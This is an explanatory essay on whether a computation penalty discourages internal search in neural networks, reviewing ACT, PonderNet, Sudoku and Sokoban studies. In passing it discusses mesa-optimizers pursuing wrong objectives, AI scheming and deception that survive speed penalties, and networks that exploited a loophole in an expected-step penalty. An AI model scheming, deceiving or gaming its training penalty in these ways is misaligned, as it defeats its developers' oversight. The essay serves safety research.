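# Testing whether a computation penalty reduced internal search in a trained network

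## The claim that a computation penalty discourages search, and what a test must show

A ponder cost is a penalty that researchers add to a neural network's training loss for each step of computation the network takes before it answers. The loss measures how badly the network does its task, and training reduces it. The penalty is usually meant to save computation, because without it nothing in training favours stopping early. It also interests AI safety researchers because it may affect what kind of algorithm a network learns. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposed that penalising running time makes a trained network less likely to search internally, that is, to generate several possible plans while it runs, predict the outcome of each and choose among them.

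Counting steps cannot show whether a computation penalty discourages search. A network trained with a ponder cost will usually take fewer steps, because the penalty is designed to reduce them. It may still search in the steps that remain, so a test must examine what the network does in those steps.

### Search, rules and how to tell them apart

In a very small example puzzle, a player stands in a corridor with a locked exit two squares to the right and a key two squares to the left. The player moves one square at a time and picks up the key by stepping on it.

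A plan is a sequence of future actions, such as "right, right" or "left, left, right, right, right, right". A network solves the puzzle by search if it generates both plans, predicts that one ends at a locked door and the other at an open one, and selects the plan that ends at the open door. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a post about penalties on running time, describes this kind of procedure as a short loop that proposes a candidate action, simulates it, scores the result, and keeps the candidate if it beats the best so far. The loop's running time is roughly the number of candidates multiplied by the time it takes to simulate one.

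Another network could make exactly the same moves with a precomputed heuristic, a rule that training has fixed in the weights and that replaces computation at run time. Here the rule would be to step towards the key until the network has it, and then step towards the exit. This network doesn't compare or predict anything, and it is also faster.

Both networks walk left, so their behaviour in this corridor cannot distinguish them. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well without running any algorithm to do so, because a designer did the searching beforehand. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure. They concede that no general and precise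 definition of "optimizer" exists, which makes it hard to judge any particular network.

Harder puzzles help somewhat. Suppose the corridor has two keys, and the nearer one is in a room whose door locks behind the player. A network following the simple rule enters the room, while a network that predicts outcomes can avoid it. Entering is a look-ahead-dependent error, a mistake that only considering later consequences would have prevented. But if the training puzzles contained many such rooms, the rule-following network could have learned a second rule ("ignore keys in rooms with self-locking doors") and would pass this test too.

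Two weaker abilities are easy to confuse with search. The first is representing a plan without having searched for it, as when a network has memorised the whole route through a familiar corridor. The second is look-ahead, in which information about specific future moves or states helps to choose the present move. A network can look ahead while considering only one line of play. For example, it might check whether the nearest key is in a trap and go to the key if it isn't, without comparing alternatives.

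Researchers study the inside of a network through its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that they train to predict a particular fact from those numbers. For example, they might record the activations in a thousand corridors, label each recording with whether the player picks up a key within the next three moves, fit the probe on most of the recordings and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

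For that, researchers use a causal intervention: they change the activations and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. If they overwrite the stored position of the key, the player should walk to the false position. This would show that the network uses the key's position, but the rule-follower uses it too. Evidence of search needs a more specific change. Researchers could alter the predicted outcome of the network's favoured plan so that the plan appears to end badly. A network that compares plans should then switch to its second choice, which a rule-follower does not have. It is difficult to find where in the activations such predictions sit, if there are any.

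### The charge and the reason to expect an effect

In its general form the penalised loss is

total loss = task loss + τ × (number of steps used)

where τ, the penalty strength, sets the price of a step. With τ at 0.01, a network that takes twelve steps pays 0.12 on top of its task loss, and a thirteenth step is worth taking only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.01. Halting mechanisms such as Adaptive Computation Time let a network learn when to stop, so that training can respond to the price.

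The formula has no term for search, so the connection rests on an argument about where the work of finding good actions gets done. Training is itself a search through possible settings of the network's weights, and Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the trained network also searches, they call it a mesa-optimizer. Training can do the work in advance, by building good rules, or heuristics, into the weights, or delegate it, by building a network that works out good actions for itself each time it runs. A penalty on the network's running time applies to delegated work but not to work done during training, so Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that training will precompute more heuristics and delegate less.

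They expect the opposite from a penalty on description length, the amount of information needed to write down the network's algorithm. A general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than a list of the turns through one long maze. The penalty therefore favours search, even in a network that is only ever given that one maze.

From this contrast they draw a conjecture, which they call speculative, that the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem cannot be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, which determines how long the circuit takes when independent gates run at the same time. A ponder cost is much more like a penalty on depth than a penalty on size, because it counts sequential steps and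 ignores how much the network computes within each one.

### The worry about wrong objectives

Although search is useful, Hubinger and colleagues worry about networks that search, because programmers choose the training objective but not the objective such a network ends up using internally. Training selects networks by their outputs, and several internal objectives can produce the same outputs on the training data.

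Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to the red objects. They call this pseudo-alignment, meaning agreement with the training objective on past data that does not hold on new data. A network of fixed rules can also fail in a new maze, but a network that searches can use all its planning ability to pursue the wrong goal.

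The same analysis calls the penalty "a double-edged sword" because it could favor a wrong objective if search survives. A network that searches must evaluate each plan against its objective, and the true objective may be slow to compute. For example, checking whether something is red could take less time than checking whether it is a door. Under a time penalty, training may then select a network that searches with a wrong but faster objective over one that searches with the right objective, even if the first does somewhat worse at the task. A penalty strong enough to reduce search but too weak to remove it could therefore leave a network more worrying than the one it replaced.

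### Dividing the work between training and run time

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when delegation is worthwhile. They measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the space of possibilities. Picking one plan out of 1,024 takes ten bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one.

Suppose an environment has *N* instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has *P* bits to spend in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It can spend some of them on building a network that performs *x* bits of optimization at run time; call the price of such a network *f(x)*. The remaining *P − f(x)* bits go into tuning the policy directly, and training has to spread them over all *N* instances. The network's own *x* bits need no spreading, because it applies them afresh to whichever instance it meets. Each instance therefore receives

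(*P − f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this largest. As long as one more bit of run-time search costs fewer than *N* bits of training, it is worth buying.

Suppose training has 1,000 bits to divide equally among instances, and producing a network capable of ten bits of search per instance uses 200 of them. With ten instances, tuning alone gives each instance 100 bits, while the searching network gives 80 + 10 = 90, so rules do better. With a hundred instances, tuning alone gives 10 bits and the searching network gives 8 + 10 = 18, so search does better. The two are equal at twenty instances. More diverse instances therefore favour search, which fits the observation of Hubinger and colleagues that the best chess and Go programs in 2019 used explicit tree search, while simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe.

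The model has no penalty for running time, but one is easy to add. If the penalty for running the search equals a loss of four bits per instance, search brings a net gain of six bits instead of ten, and the break-even point moves from twenty instances to about thirty-three. At a hundred instances search is still better, by 14 bits to 10. Only a penalty of ten bits or more per instance removes the advantage at every level of diversity. By this calculation, a mild penalty discourages search in borderline cases but not where search is most useful.

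The model's prediction depends heavily on what counts as an instance. The key-and-exit rule solves every simple corridor, so a million corridors may count as a single instance in the model's sense. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their definition of *N* is vague and that the model makes questionable simplifying assumptions. The model also assumes that the difficulty of building a searching network does not depend on how varied the environment is. It gives a reason to expect a pull in one direction, but no way to predict what value of τ would overcome it.

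### Doubts about the penalty

One objection is that search may use only a small share of a large network's computation, with most going into recognising inputs and recalling stored information. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* quotes Joe Carlsmith's illustration of a similar point about scheming, in which an AI performs well in training as a strategy to protect its long-term goals. If a network can take up to 10,000 serial steps and the extra reasoning behind scheming needs ten, that reasoning uses about 0.1% of the computation.

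If, in those proportions, ten of the network's 10,000 steps are search and together lower the task loss by 0.5, removing them reduces the ponder cost by 10τ. Removal therefore lowers the total loss only if τ exceeds 0.05. At τ = 0.05, the ponder cost of all 10,000 steps is 500, a thousand times the reduction in task loss from search, and removing any other step that lowers the task loss by less than 0.05 also lowers the total loss. The penalty would remove much of the network's ordinary competence before it removed the search. A τ that large might also prevent training from finding any network that does the task well.

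The same post also guesses that pressure for speed hardly matters for a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write out long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning. It gives a 75% chance that if such a model began training with a short passage of scheming at the start of its reasoning, a comparable amount of training with a mild length penalty would not remove it. This is a forecast about scheming, not an experiment on search, but the reason behind it, that training leaves enough slack for small inefficiencies to persist, would also apply to a search routine that uses little compute. It applies much less to a small network that does little except solve puzzles, where search, if present, might take up most of the running time.

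A heavy penalty may also produce a network that scores well on puzzles like those in training but fails on unfamiliar ones. Search works out an answer for each new case, while a precomputed rule becomes less reliable the more the new case differs from the old ones. Anyone hoping to use the penalty for safety would have to accept this loss of generalization or find a way to avoid it.

Hubinger himself later argued, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, that even heavy penalties on running time do not rule out deception, in which a system behaves as if it had the intended objective without having it. His argument rests on meta-learning. If the tasks are varied enough, the fastest program may be one that finds a suitable procedure for each task as it runs, and that program's speed does not guarantee that the procedures it finds are the fastest ones, or harmless. This weakens the hope that a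 heavy enough time penalty would prevent deception, but it does not refute the 2019 hypothesis, which is only that such a penalty disfavours search.

### What fewer steps could mean

Two hypothetical networks have the same architecture, data and training budget, but only one is trained with the penalty. Both run in ticks. A tick is one application of the network's recurrent layers, which are applied repeatedly to their own output. The network without the penalty evaluates six plans for two ticks each and answers after twelve ticks. The network with the penalty answers after four. There are at least four possible explanations for this difference.

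- Search is gone. The network spends its four ticks recognising the situation and applying rules that training has precomputed. This is what the hypothesis predicts.
- The same search runs with less waste. The network has learned to propose only the two most promising plans, and still predicts their outcomes and selects between them. A chess player who no longer bothers with silly moves has not stopped calculating.
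- Search has moved to unpriced computation, meaning computation that the penalty does not count. The network may evaluate all six plans side by side within each tick, using units that the other network leaves idle. If the charge covers only ticks beyond the first for each action, it may instead store half-finished work in its memory and continue during the free tick of the next action.
- The network has simply become worse. Four ticks are too few to work out where the walls are, and it guesses.

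The counter reads four in every case because it measures how long the network ran, and all four changes shorten the run. Plotting ticks against τ does not distinguish them either, because a smooth decline could come from rules gradually replacing search, better proposals, more work per tick or the network getting worse at the puzzles. The network could also combine these changes, for example by using rules for the easy puzzles and a trimmed search for the hard ones.

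Measuring the success rate as well only partly narrows the explanations. If the penalised network solves as many puzzles as before, it is unlikely to be simply incompetent, but it could be using rules, searching with less computation, or searching where the penalty does not apply. If it solves fewer, the penalty may have damaged the network generally or removed search in particular. A network that has lost only search should still solve puzzles that need no foresight and fail mainly where the obvious move leads into a trap, whereas a generally damaged network should fail on both kinds. Failures mainly on trap puzzles could also come from a search that survives but stops too early to reach the trap, so a test must also look inside the network for evidence that it compares plans, including in places the penalty does not reach.

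The test must also examine the unpenalised network. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that developers spend far more computation on training many machine-learning systems than on running them, and that training such systems seemed more likely to produce a collection of finely tuned heuristics than search, even without a penalty. If the unpenalised network never searched, the ponder cost had no search to reduce, and the drop from twelve ticks to four must have some other explanation.

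## Adaptive Computation Time: what happens to networks as the penalty rises

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced ACT, an algorithm that lets a network learn how many steps, or ticks, to compute before it answers. Graves penalized each step and trained twenty networks at every penalty strength, so his results show how running time and errors change together as the penalty rises. They also show several reasons other than a loss of search why a step count might fall, but they cannot show whether search disappears, because none of his tasks requires it.

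### From halting values to a ponder cost

An ordinary recurrent network applies its layers once to each input and then moves on to the next. Under ACT it can apply them several times to the same input, and a one-bit flag marks the first of these steps so that the network can distinguish a new input from more work on the old one. After each step an extra output, the halting unit, produces a value between 0 and 1. The algorithm keeps a running total of these values and stops the network at the first step where the total reaches 0.99. (With a threshold of exactly 1, the network could never stop after a single step.)

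ACT also uses the halting values as weights. It outputs a weighted average of the answers from all the steps, and it averages the network's internal state in the same way before the next input arrives. The weights must add up to 1, so the last step gets the weight left over from the earlier steps, which Graves calls the remainder, *R*.

Suppose the halting values for one input are 0.10, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. The running total goes 0.10, 0.35, 0.65, 1.05, so the network stops at the fourth step and the number of steps, *N*, is 4. The remainder is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, and it replaces 0.40 as the weight of the fourth step. If the four steps put the probability of "yes" at 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, the network's output is

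0.10 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.675.

The ponder cost for this input is *N* + *R* = 4.35. Training adds up the ponder costs of all the inputs in a sequence and minimises

total loss = task loss + τ × (sum of *N* + *R*),

so at τ = 0.01 this input adds 0.0435 to the loss.

The formula includes the remainder *R* because *N* is a whole number. A small change to the network's weights usually leaves *N* at 4, so *N* provides no useful gradient, whereas *R* changes smoothly. Training therefore treats *N* as fixed and lowers *R* by raising the earlier halting values. Suppose the first three values become 0.30, 0.35 and 0.33. They total 0.98, just short of the threshold, so the network still takes four steps, with a remainder of 0.02 and a cost of 4.02. If the third value then rises to 0.34, the network stops after three steps and the cost drops to 3.35.

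According to Graves's gradients, moving a little weight from the last step to an earlier one lowers the penalty by exactly τ per unit of weight moved. Training therefore moves the weight whenever doing so raises the task loss by less than τ per unit.

### Four tasks at many penalty strengths

Graves trained networks on four artificial tasks at penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 1. He counted a sequence as wrong if any of its outputs was wrong.

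In the parity task, the network received 64 numbers at once, some of them bits with a value of 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and had to report whether the number of ones was odd. Networks without ACT got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT, the mean error was below 5% when the penalty τ was 0.03 or less. In the more successful networks, which had intermediate penalties, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of bits, and generally grew faster when τ was lower. When τ was too high, the number of steps barely changed with the number of bits, and errors rose sharply on inputs with more bits. At the lowest penalties, equally accurate networks differed widely in running time, and some took many more steps once there were more than about 32 bits, which Graves took as a sign of an inefficient algorithm.

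In the logic task, the network received two truth values and between one and ten logic gates, such as AND or XOR, to apply in order. Each sequence had up to ten such inputs, with each new input starting from the previous result. The error rate was about 20% without ACT and almost zero with a penalty τ of 0.01 or less. At higher penalties, the networks dropped to one step per input, after which they behaved exactly like networks without ACT.

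On the addition task, by contrast, ACT networks achieved perfect results at every τ that Graves tried. The network read up to five numbers of up to five digits each and gave the running total. The number of steps grew about linearly with the number of digits, and at the highest penalties each additional digit added close to one step. These heavily penalised networks also needed fewer training examples than the others, which Graves found unusual.

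In the sorting task, the network had to sort between two and fifteen random numbers. ACT reduced the error from around 12% to around 6% at the best τ, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation as those without ACT.

Graves also trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. Errors were similar with and without ACT, and at all penalties. The ACT networks took extra steps at spaces, commas and full stops, but not on long ID numbers, which are hard to predict however long a network computes. The networks therefore used extra steps where these reduced the loss, which was not always where prediction was hardest.

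These comparisons with networks lacking ACT confound learned halting with extra computation. *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) separated the two by testing a network that repeats every input a fixed number of times. This network did as well as ACT or better on the tasks considered, which included parity and addition. The benefit on those tasks seems to come simply from having more steps, so a study of the penalty needs an unpenalised network that can also take extra steps.

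### Lost computation, trimmed waste and larger chunks

In the parity and logic tasks, a high τ removed computation that the networks needed, so in the previous section's terms they simply became worse. Their errors were concentrated on the long inputs, which require the most steps, and they lost most of the advantage that ACT had given them.

The addition networks at higher penalties kept a perfect score while taking one step per digit, which is what Graves expected of an efficient method of long addition. Networks at lower penalties took more steps to reach the same score. This suggests that the penalty removed unnecessary steps and left the same kind of method, working through the number digit by digit.

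Graves also speculated that penalised networks do the same task in larger chunks. A parity network might compute the parity of two bits per step at a low τ and eight bits per step at a higher one, then combine the results. In the logic task, the networks with the lowest τ clustered around five or six steps per input. This is close to the average number of gates, and so to the number of steps a network would need if it applied one gate at a time. Networks without ACT, and those with a high τ, made abruptly more errors beyond five gates. Graves suggested that five might be the most gates a network can learn as a single composite operation.

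This conjecture is the closest that ACT research comes to the hypothesis about search, because a composite operation is a kind of precomputed heuristic. Training works out the combined effect of several gates, and the network no longer computes the intermediate results. This would probably have a limit, because the number of cases multiplies with each added gate. With ten kinds of gate and four combinations of starting values, a table of results has 40 entries for one gate, 400 for two and 400,000 for five. If the possible plans in a puzzle multiply in the same way, precomputation may be able to replace short searches but not long ones.

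However, Graves inferred the chunks from step counts and error rates and did not look inside the networks. A probe could test the idea by trying to read the truth value after each gate from a network's activations. The probe should find these values in a network that applies gates one at a time, because that network must compute them, but a network with a composite table doesn't have to contain them.

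None of these tasks requires search. To find the parity of a row of bits, a network can flip a switch at each 1. It applies logic gates in a given order and adds digits from right to left. Sorting requires comparing numbers, but not comparing plans by their predicted outcomes. All four tasks need iterative computation, in which each step builds on the previous result without proposing alternatives that might be rejected. The sweeps therefore show that a penalty can shorten, damage or perhaps compress iteration, but they don't show what it does to a network that compares plans.

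### A loophole in charging for expected time

ACT penalizes the number of steps a network actually runs. In a footnote, Graves describes penalizing the expected number of steps instead, which looks more natural. He treated each halting value as the probability of stopping at that step if the network had not already stopped. The networks learned to keep the expected number low while running for much longer, which Graves calls cheating.

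Suppose the first halting value is 0.98, just below the threshold, the next eight are 0, and the tenth is 1. The probability of stopping at the first step is 0.98, and the probability of stopping at the tenth is the remaining 0.02, so the expected number of steps is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18.

The network runs ten steps but is penalized for only 1.18. The tenth step's answer can still dominate the output, even with a weight of only 0.02. If the first step outputs −1 with a weight of 0.98 and the tenth outputs 200, the weighted sum is −0.98 + 4 = 3.02. The networks had learned to shrink the weight of the late steps and enlarge their outputs to compensate. ACT's own formula would have given 10.02 for the same input, because *N* counts every step.

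*Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov, 2017) gives the same reason for not optimising the expected number of steps directly in deep networks. Figurnov and colleagues instead sampled the stopping decisions, or a smoothed version of them, during training. The ten steps in the example were unpenalised computation, and anyone who relied on the expected number of steps would have concluded that the penalty had almost eliminated that computation.

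A similar problem arises when the penalty is on a network's size. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) penalized image-recognition networks for the size of the weights in each layer and channel. A network could shrink the weights of a heavily penalized unit and amplify its signal downstream, so that the unit looked unused while still carrying information. They prevented this by adding random noise to the activations, which drowns out any signal that becomes too faint.

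### PonderNet's preset distribution

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the idea of a halting probability but changed both parts of the loss. In PonderNet every step produces a complete answer of its own. The network's halting output after step *n* gives λₙ, the probability of stopping there if it is still running, so the overall probability of stopping at step *n* is

*p*ₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁).

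Training minimises

Σ *p*ₙ × (task loss of the answer at step *n*) + β × KL(*p* ‖ preset distribution).

PonderNet computes a loss for each answer and then averages the losses, whereas ACT averages the answers first and computes one loss on the result. PonderNet's method closes Graves's loophole. If a network stops at the first step with probability 0.98, the loss on its first answer gets 98% of the weight in the task loss, so a huge output at step ten cannot make up for a bad first answer.

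KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The preset distribution is geometric, with the same chance of stopping, λₚ, at every step, so its average is about 1/λₚ steps. Setting λₚ to 0.1 pulls the network towards an average of about ten steps.

Although this looks quite unlike a ponder cost, it contains one. When the divergence is written out, it equals

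−ln(1 − λₚ) × (expected number of steps) − (entropy of *p*) + a constant,

where entropy measures how widely the network spreads its stopping times. Figurnov and colleagues had already shown that a geometric preference for early stopping gives the same linear charge as ACT. PonderNet adds a reward for spreading, so a network that always stopped at the first step would pay for that too. With β at 0.01, the value Banino and colleagues used, λₚ = 0.1 corresponds to a charge of about 0.001 per step and λₚ = 0.9 to about 0.023.

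On parity, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. It failed only when λₚ was 0.9, which sets an average of about one step. When λₚ was 0.1, the networks settled at about three steps, far below the preset average of ten. When Banino and colleagues retrained ACT on parity, it solved the task at only a few values of τ, and results varied widely between random starting points. ACT did better in Graves's own sweep, but that used a limit of 100 steps instead of 20 and a lower learning rate, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

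### Running a network past its halting point

To look for useful extra computation, one can make a network run longer than it would by itself and see whether its answers improve. PonderNet allows this because its stopping probabilities can never add up to more than 1, however many steps it runs, and each extra step gives another complete answer. Banino and colleagues trained it on parity inputs with up to 48 non-zero elements and tested it on inputs with 49 to 96. In this test, its own halting rule extended the run to about five steps, nearly twice as many as on inputs like those in training. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate, while ACT performed at chance.

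ACT has no sensible way to include additional steps. In the worked example, the first four steps use up all the weight, so adding a fifth answer to the average would push the total weight above 1. A researcher could read the fifth answer alone, but training only ever scored the average.

*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) measured how much this mismatch can matter. A looped language model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through the same block of layers several times. The study trained such models from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion parameters and eight passes per token. Some of them, like ACT, learned from a weighted mixture of all the passes. Reading only the eighth pass in those models raised the loss by about 0.2 bits per byte, which is most of the 0.24 gap between the study's smallest and largest models. Doing the same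 in models that had learned from a separate score for every pass, as in PonderNet, did not raise the loss.

An ACT network can sometimes improve when it runs longer. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) trained ACT networks on very hard Sudoku puzzles with a limit of 18 steps, then ran them for 64. A network trained with a ponder cost solved 52% of puzzles at step 18, 66% at step 36 and 64% at the end. That is a gain of 14 points by step 36, but networks of this kind solve about 57% when they halt normally, so the gain over ordinary use is about nine points. The other working networks gained only four to six points. Because the penalised network gained the most here, a large gain may mean that the penalty cut the computation short, rather than that the network escaped the penalty's effects.

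Training a PonderNet-style network multiplies each step's loss by the probability of stopping there, so steps at which the network rarely stops receive little training. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes more generally that a halting mechanism determines which depths receive supervision as well as when the network stops. If a penalised network does badly when forced to take ten steps, it may never have learned to produce an answer at the tenth.

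Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, give the clearest view of how such a network uses its steps. They trained small looped transformers with PonderNet's loss to add numbers written last digit first. Networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits stayed above 99% accuracy up to 34 digits, and those trained on up to 40 digits did so up to 72. The tests allowed more steps than training, and the networks took more steps for longer answers. A comparison network that always ran 40 steps learned the training lengths but did much worse on longer ones. This comparison used a single training run, and its result contrasts with the 2018 result with fixed repeats, so the value of learned halting probably depends on the task and on whether the test goes beyond the training range.

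Ibrahimli and colleagues also trained probes at each step. The probes could decode a digit's position in the answer only around the time the network was working on that digit. The correct digit became decodable at about the same time, and the halting probability rose once it was available. Later digits followed at later steps. This looks like schoolbook addition, done one digit at a time. They call the evidence observational because they did not intervene on the activations. If their reading is right, this internal evidence confirms that long running times and successful generalisation can come from iteration without search.

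### The same penalty strength, different networks

Sapunov's Sudoku networks also show how much the result depends on when the penalty begins. Each network was a Universal Transformer, which applies a single transformer block repeatedly and uses ACT to decide when to stop. The networks in this comparison differed in the ponder cost:

| Penalty strength | Schedule | Average steps | Puzzles solved |
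|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | about 17 | 56.9% |
| 0.001 | phased in over 20,000 training steps | 11.4 | 57.0% |
| 0.001 | full strength from the start | 3.7 | 3.8% |

Phasing in the penalty gradually cut the number of steps by about a third without reducing accuracy. Applying the same penalty at full strength from the start produced a network that stopped early and solved almost nothing. The full-strength row comes from one training run, and the other two rows come from three runs each. Plausibly, the network learns to compute for longer only after doing so has improved its results in training, which can't happen if the penalty makes it stop early first.

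Networks could get stuck in this way even without a penalty. With the usual starting value for the halting unit, they initially stopped after about two steps, and nine of thirteen runs never became good at the task. Graves had recommended a starting value that makes networks stop even sooner, to avoid very long runs early in training. Sapunov instead started the halting unit at about 0.05, so that networks began by computing for many steps, and most of the configurations that had failed then succeeded. A low step count can therefore result from the starting value rather than the penalty.

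*LT2* (2026) describes similar instability when training looped language models. A small change to the weight of the ponder cost can switch a model from stopping after one pass on every token to always running to the limit. This is one reason the researchers chose a fixed number of passes. An experiment that compares τ = 0 with only one positive value could easily produce a model at one of these extremes.

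Solving Sudoku is closer to search than computing parity or adding numbers, because a conventional solver handles hard puzzles by guessing a digit, following the consequences and backtracking from contradictions. Sapunov's networks may not work this way. Some of their attention heads (the parts that pass information between positions) came to follow the rows, columns and boxes of the grid, which suggests that the networks eliminate digits step by step.

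*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) tested whether running time increases with difficulty on 42,023 such puzzles. For two looped networks, the time until halting correlated with the number of times a solver had to backtrack (rank correlations of 0.365 and 0.202) and almost as strongly with the number of blank cells (0.356 and 0.201). The longer runs could therefore come from something like backtracking or from having more cells to fill in.

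### Counts that do not measure computation

The average number of passes a network predicts can be far from the number it runs. The halting units of Wu and colleagues' mixture-trained models predicted fewer than four passes per token on average, but in use the models ran between 7.6 and 7.9 of the eight. The usual rule stops a token once 90% of its stopping probability is used up, so a token with 18% of its probability on the last pass has to run all eight, even if its average is 3.7. The gap arises because the rule uses a 90% threshold instead of the average, not because of a loophole in the loss.

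Scoring every pass separately did not by itself solve the problem. With β at 0.01, tokens still ran more than six passes, even under a rule that stopped them once their cumulative stopping probability reached 5%. With β at 0.1 and a 30% threshold, they ran about three. The higher β also moved useful work into the first pass. After one pass, the model went from about 0.3 bits per byte worse than a comparison model trained with varying numbers of passes to about 0.06 better.

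That resembles Graves's larger chunks, but Wu and colleagues have a simpler explanation. The pull shifts stopping probability to the early passes, so training gives those passes more weight and they improve. Their mixture-trained models did not improve in this way when the pull was stronger. A penalised network may therefore answer well after one pass because training gave that pass more weight, not because the penalty led it to a different algorithm.

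The saving in running time was even smaller. When the models processed 32 texts together, they had to continue until the slowest token had stopped, which took 4.4 to 4.7 passes, although the average token needed only about three. This matters more for running time than for the hypothesis about search, but it also allows computation that the penalty doesn't count, because in these batches the models kept processing tokens that had already stopped and storing information that later tokens could use.

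Not every method called ACT penalizes computation. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) describes ACT in the Tiny Recursive Model, another network for puzzles, as a halting output trained to predict whether the current answer is correct. The model solves most Sudoku puzzles in one to three steps. These low counts reflect its confidence in the answer and can be explained without a time penalty.

### Exchanging time for width

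Sapunov also varied the room a network has within each step, by changing its number of memory tokens (extra positions in which it can keep intermediate results) while holding the penalty strength fixed. The last column of the results multiplies the average number of steps by the number of positions the network processes in each:

| Memory tokens | Average steps | Puzzles solved | Positions × steps |
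|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.6 | 57.1% | 1,032 |
| 16 | 11.5 | 58.0% | 1,116 |
| 32 | 10.3 | 56.9% | 1,163 |
| 64 | 8.3 | 54.9% | 1,196 |

The number of steps fell by more than a quarter, while total computation rose slightly. Each row is a single training run, and Sapunov changed the memory directly, so the change was not an effect of the penalty. Still, the results show that a network with enough memory can reach similar accuracy in fewer, larger steps.

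Butkus and colleagues trained 1,273 small recurrent networks to classify images in up to five time steps. They penalized channels (breadth), layers (depth) and time separately, so training could trade one for another. When breadth and depth were not penalized, raising the time penalty from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy only from 88% to 85%. When both were heavily penalized, the same increase lowered it from 54% to 38%. Among the most efficient networks with at least 70% accuracy, average time ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 steps, and extra steps could make up for fewer channels or layers. If a test uses a wide network and penalizes only its steps, the network can therefore easily use its width to stay accurate, whatever happens to its algorithm.

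Butkus and colleagues also compared which images the networks got wrong. Shallow networks shared one set of mistakes and deep networks another, which suggests that the depth penalty changed how they solved the task. The mistakes showed hardly any such pattern when the networks were sorted by time penalty, and the researchers take this to mean that extra time steps refine the computation without changing its kind. However, every network ran all five steps, and the penalty affected only how much the final answer relied on the later ones. When a network still runs every step, and one step is often enough for the task, there is little opportunity for a time penalty to replace one algorithm with another.

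## Sokoban networks given extra time to think

Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. It is better suited to testing for search than Graves's tasks, because a player who does not look ahead often makes a level impossible to finish. Researchers have tested whether networks that play Sokoban do better with more time before their first move. The results show what could be measured in networks trained with and without a ponder cost. They do not show the effect of that cost, because the networks tested had none.

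### How one push can lose a level

A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and wall squares with some boxes and an equal number of targets. The player moves up, down, left or right and wins by getting every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is empty.

The player cannot pull boxes, so some pushes are irreversible. To undo a push to the right, the player has to stand to the right of the box and push it left. If the box is in a corner, the player cannot stand there, and the box stays in the corner for the rest of the game. A box against an outer wall can slide along the wall but never leave it, so the level is lost unless that box can reach a target beside the wall.

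Some pushes look like progress but make the puzzle unsolvable. Suppose one target is in a doorway and another box is in the room behind it. Pushing a box onto the doorway target fills that target, but the player can then never get into the room to move the other box. This push is a look-ahead-dependent error because only its later consequences make it wrong.

*AI planning in the imagination* (2023) attributes the difficulty of Sokoban partly to the number of possible moves and the length of solutions. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

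Most research on Sokoban networks uses computer-generated levels that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) released with *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* in three grades of difficulty. Each level has four boxes on a 10×10 grid, including the outer wall. The easiest grade, "unfiltered", contains levels as the generator produced them. For the medium grade, Guez and colleagues kept only levels that a small network failed ten times with its memory erased after every move. For the hard grade, they kept medium levels that a stronger network, with its memory intact, also failed ten times. The medium levels therefore favour networks that carry work over from one move to the next, so extra time may help more on these levels than on unfiltered ones.

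The network earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every move. Training also discounts each reward by 3% for every move of delay, so at the start of a level that takes 30 moves, the finishing bonus is worth 10 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4 points. Pushing a box into the doorway earns 1 point immediately but loses the bonus worth about 4, so training does reward foresight, although the 1 point is much easier to learn about.

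### Three layers, three ticks per move

Guez and colleagues called their architecture a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. Each update changes a square's numbers based on the layer's inputs and memory at that square and its immediate neighbours. DRC(3,3) stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times, called ticks, before each move. The output of the top layer feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, so a signal can pass through nine layer updates before the network acts.

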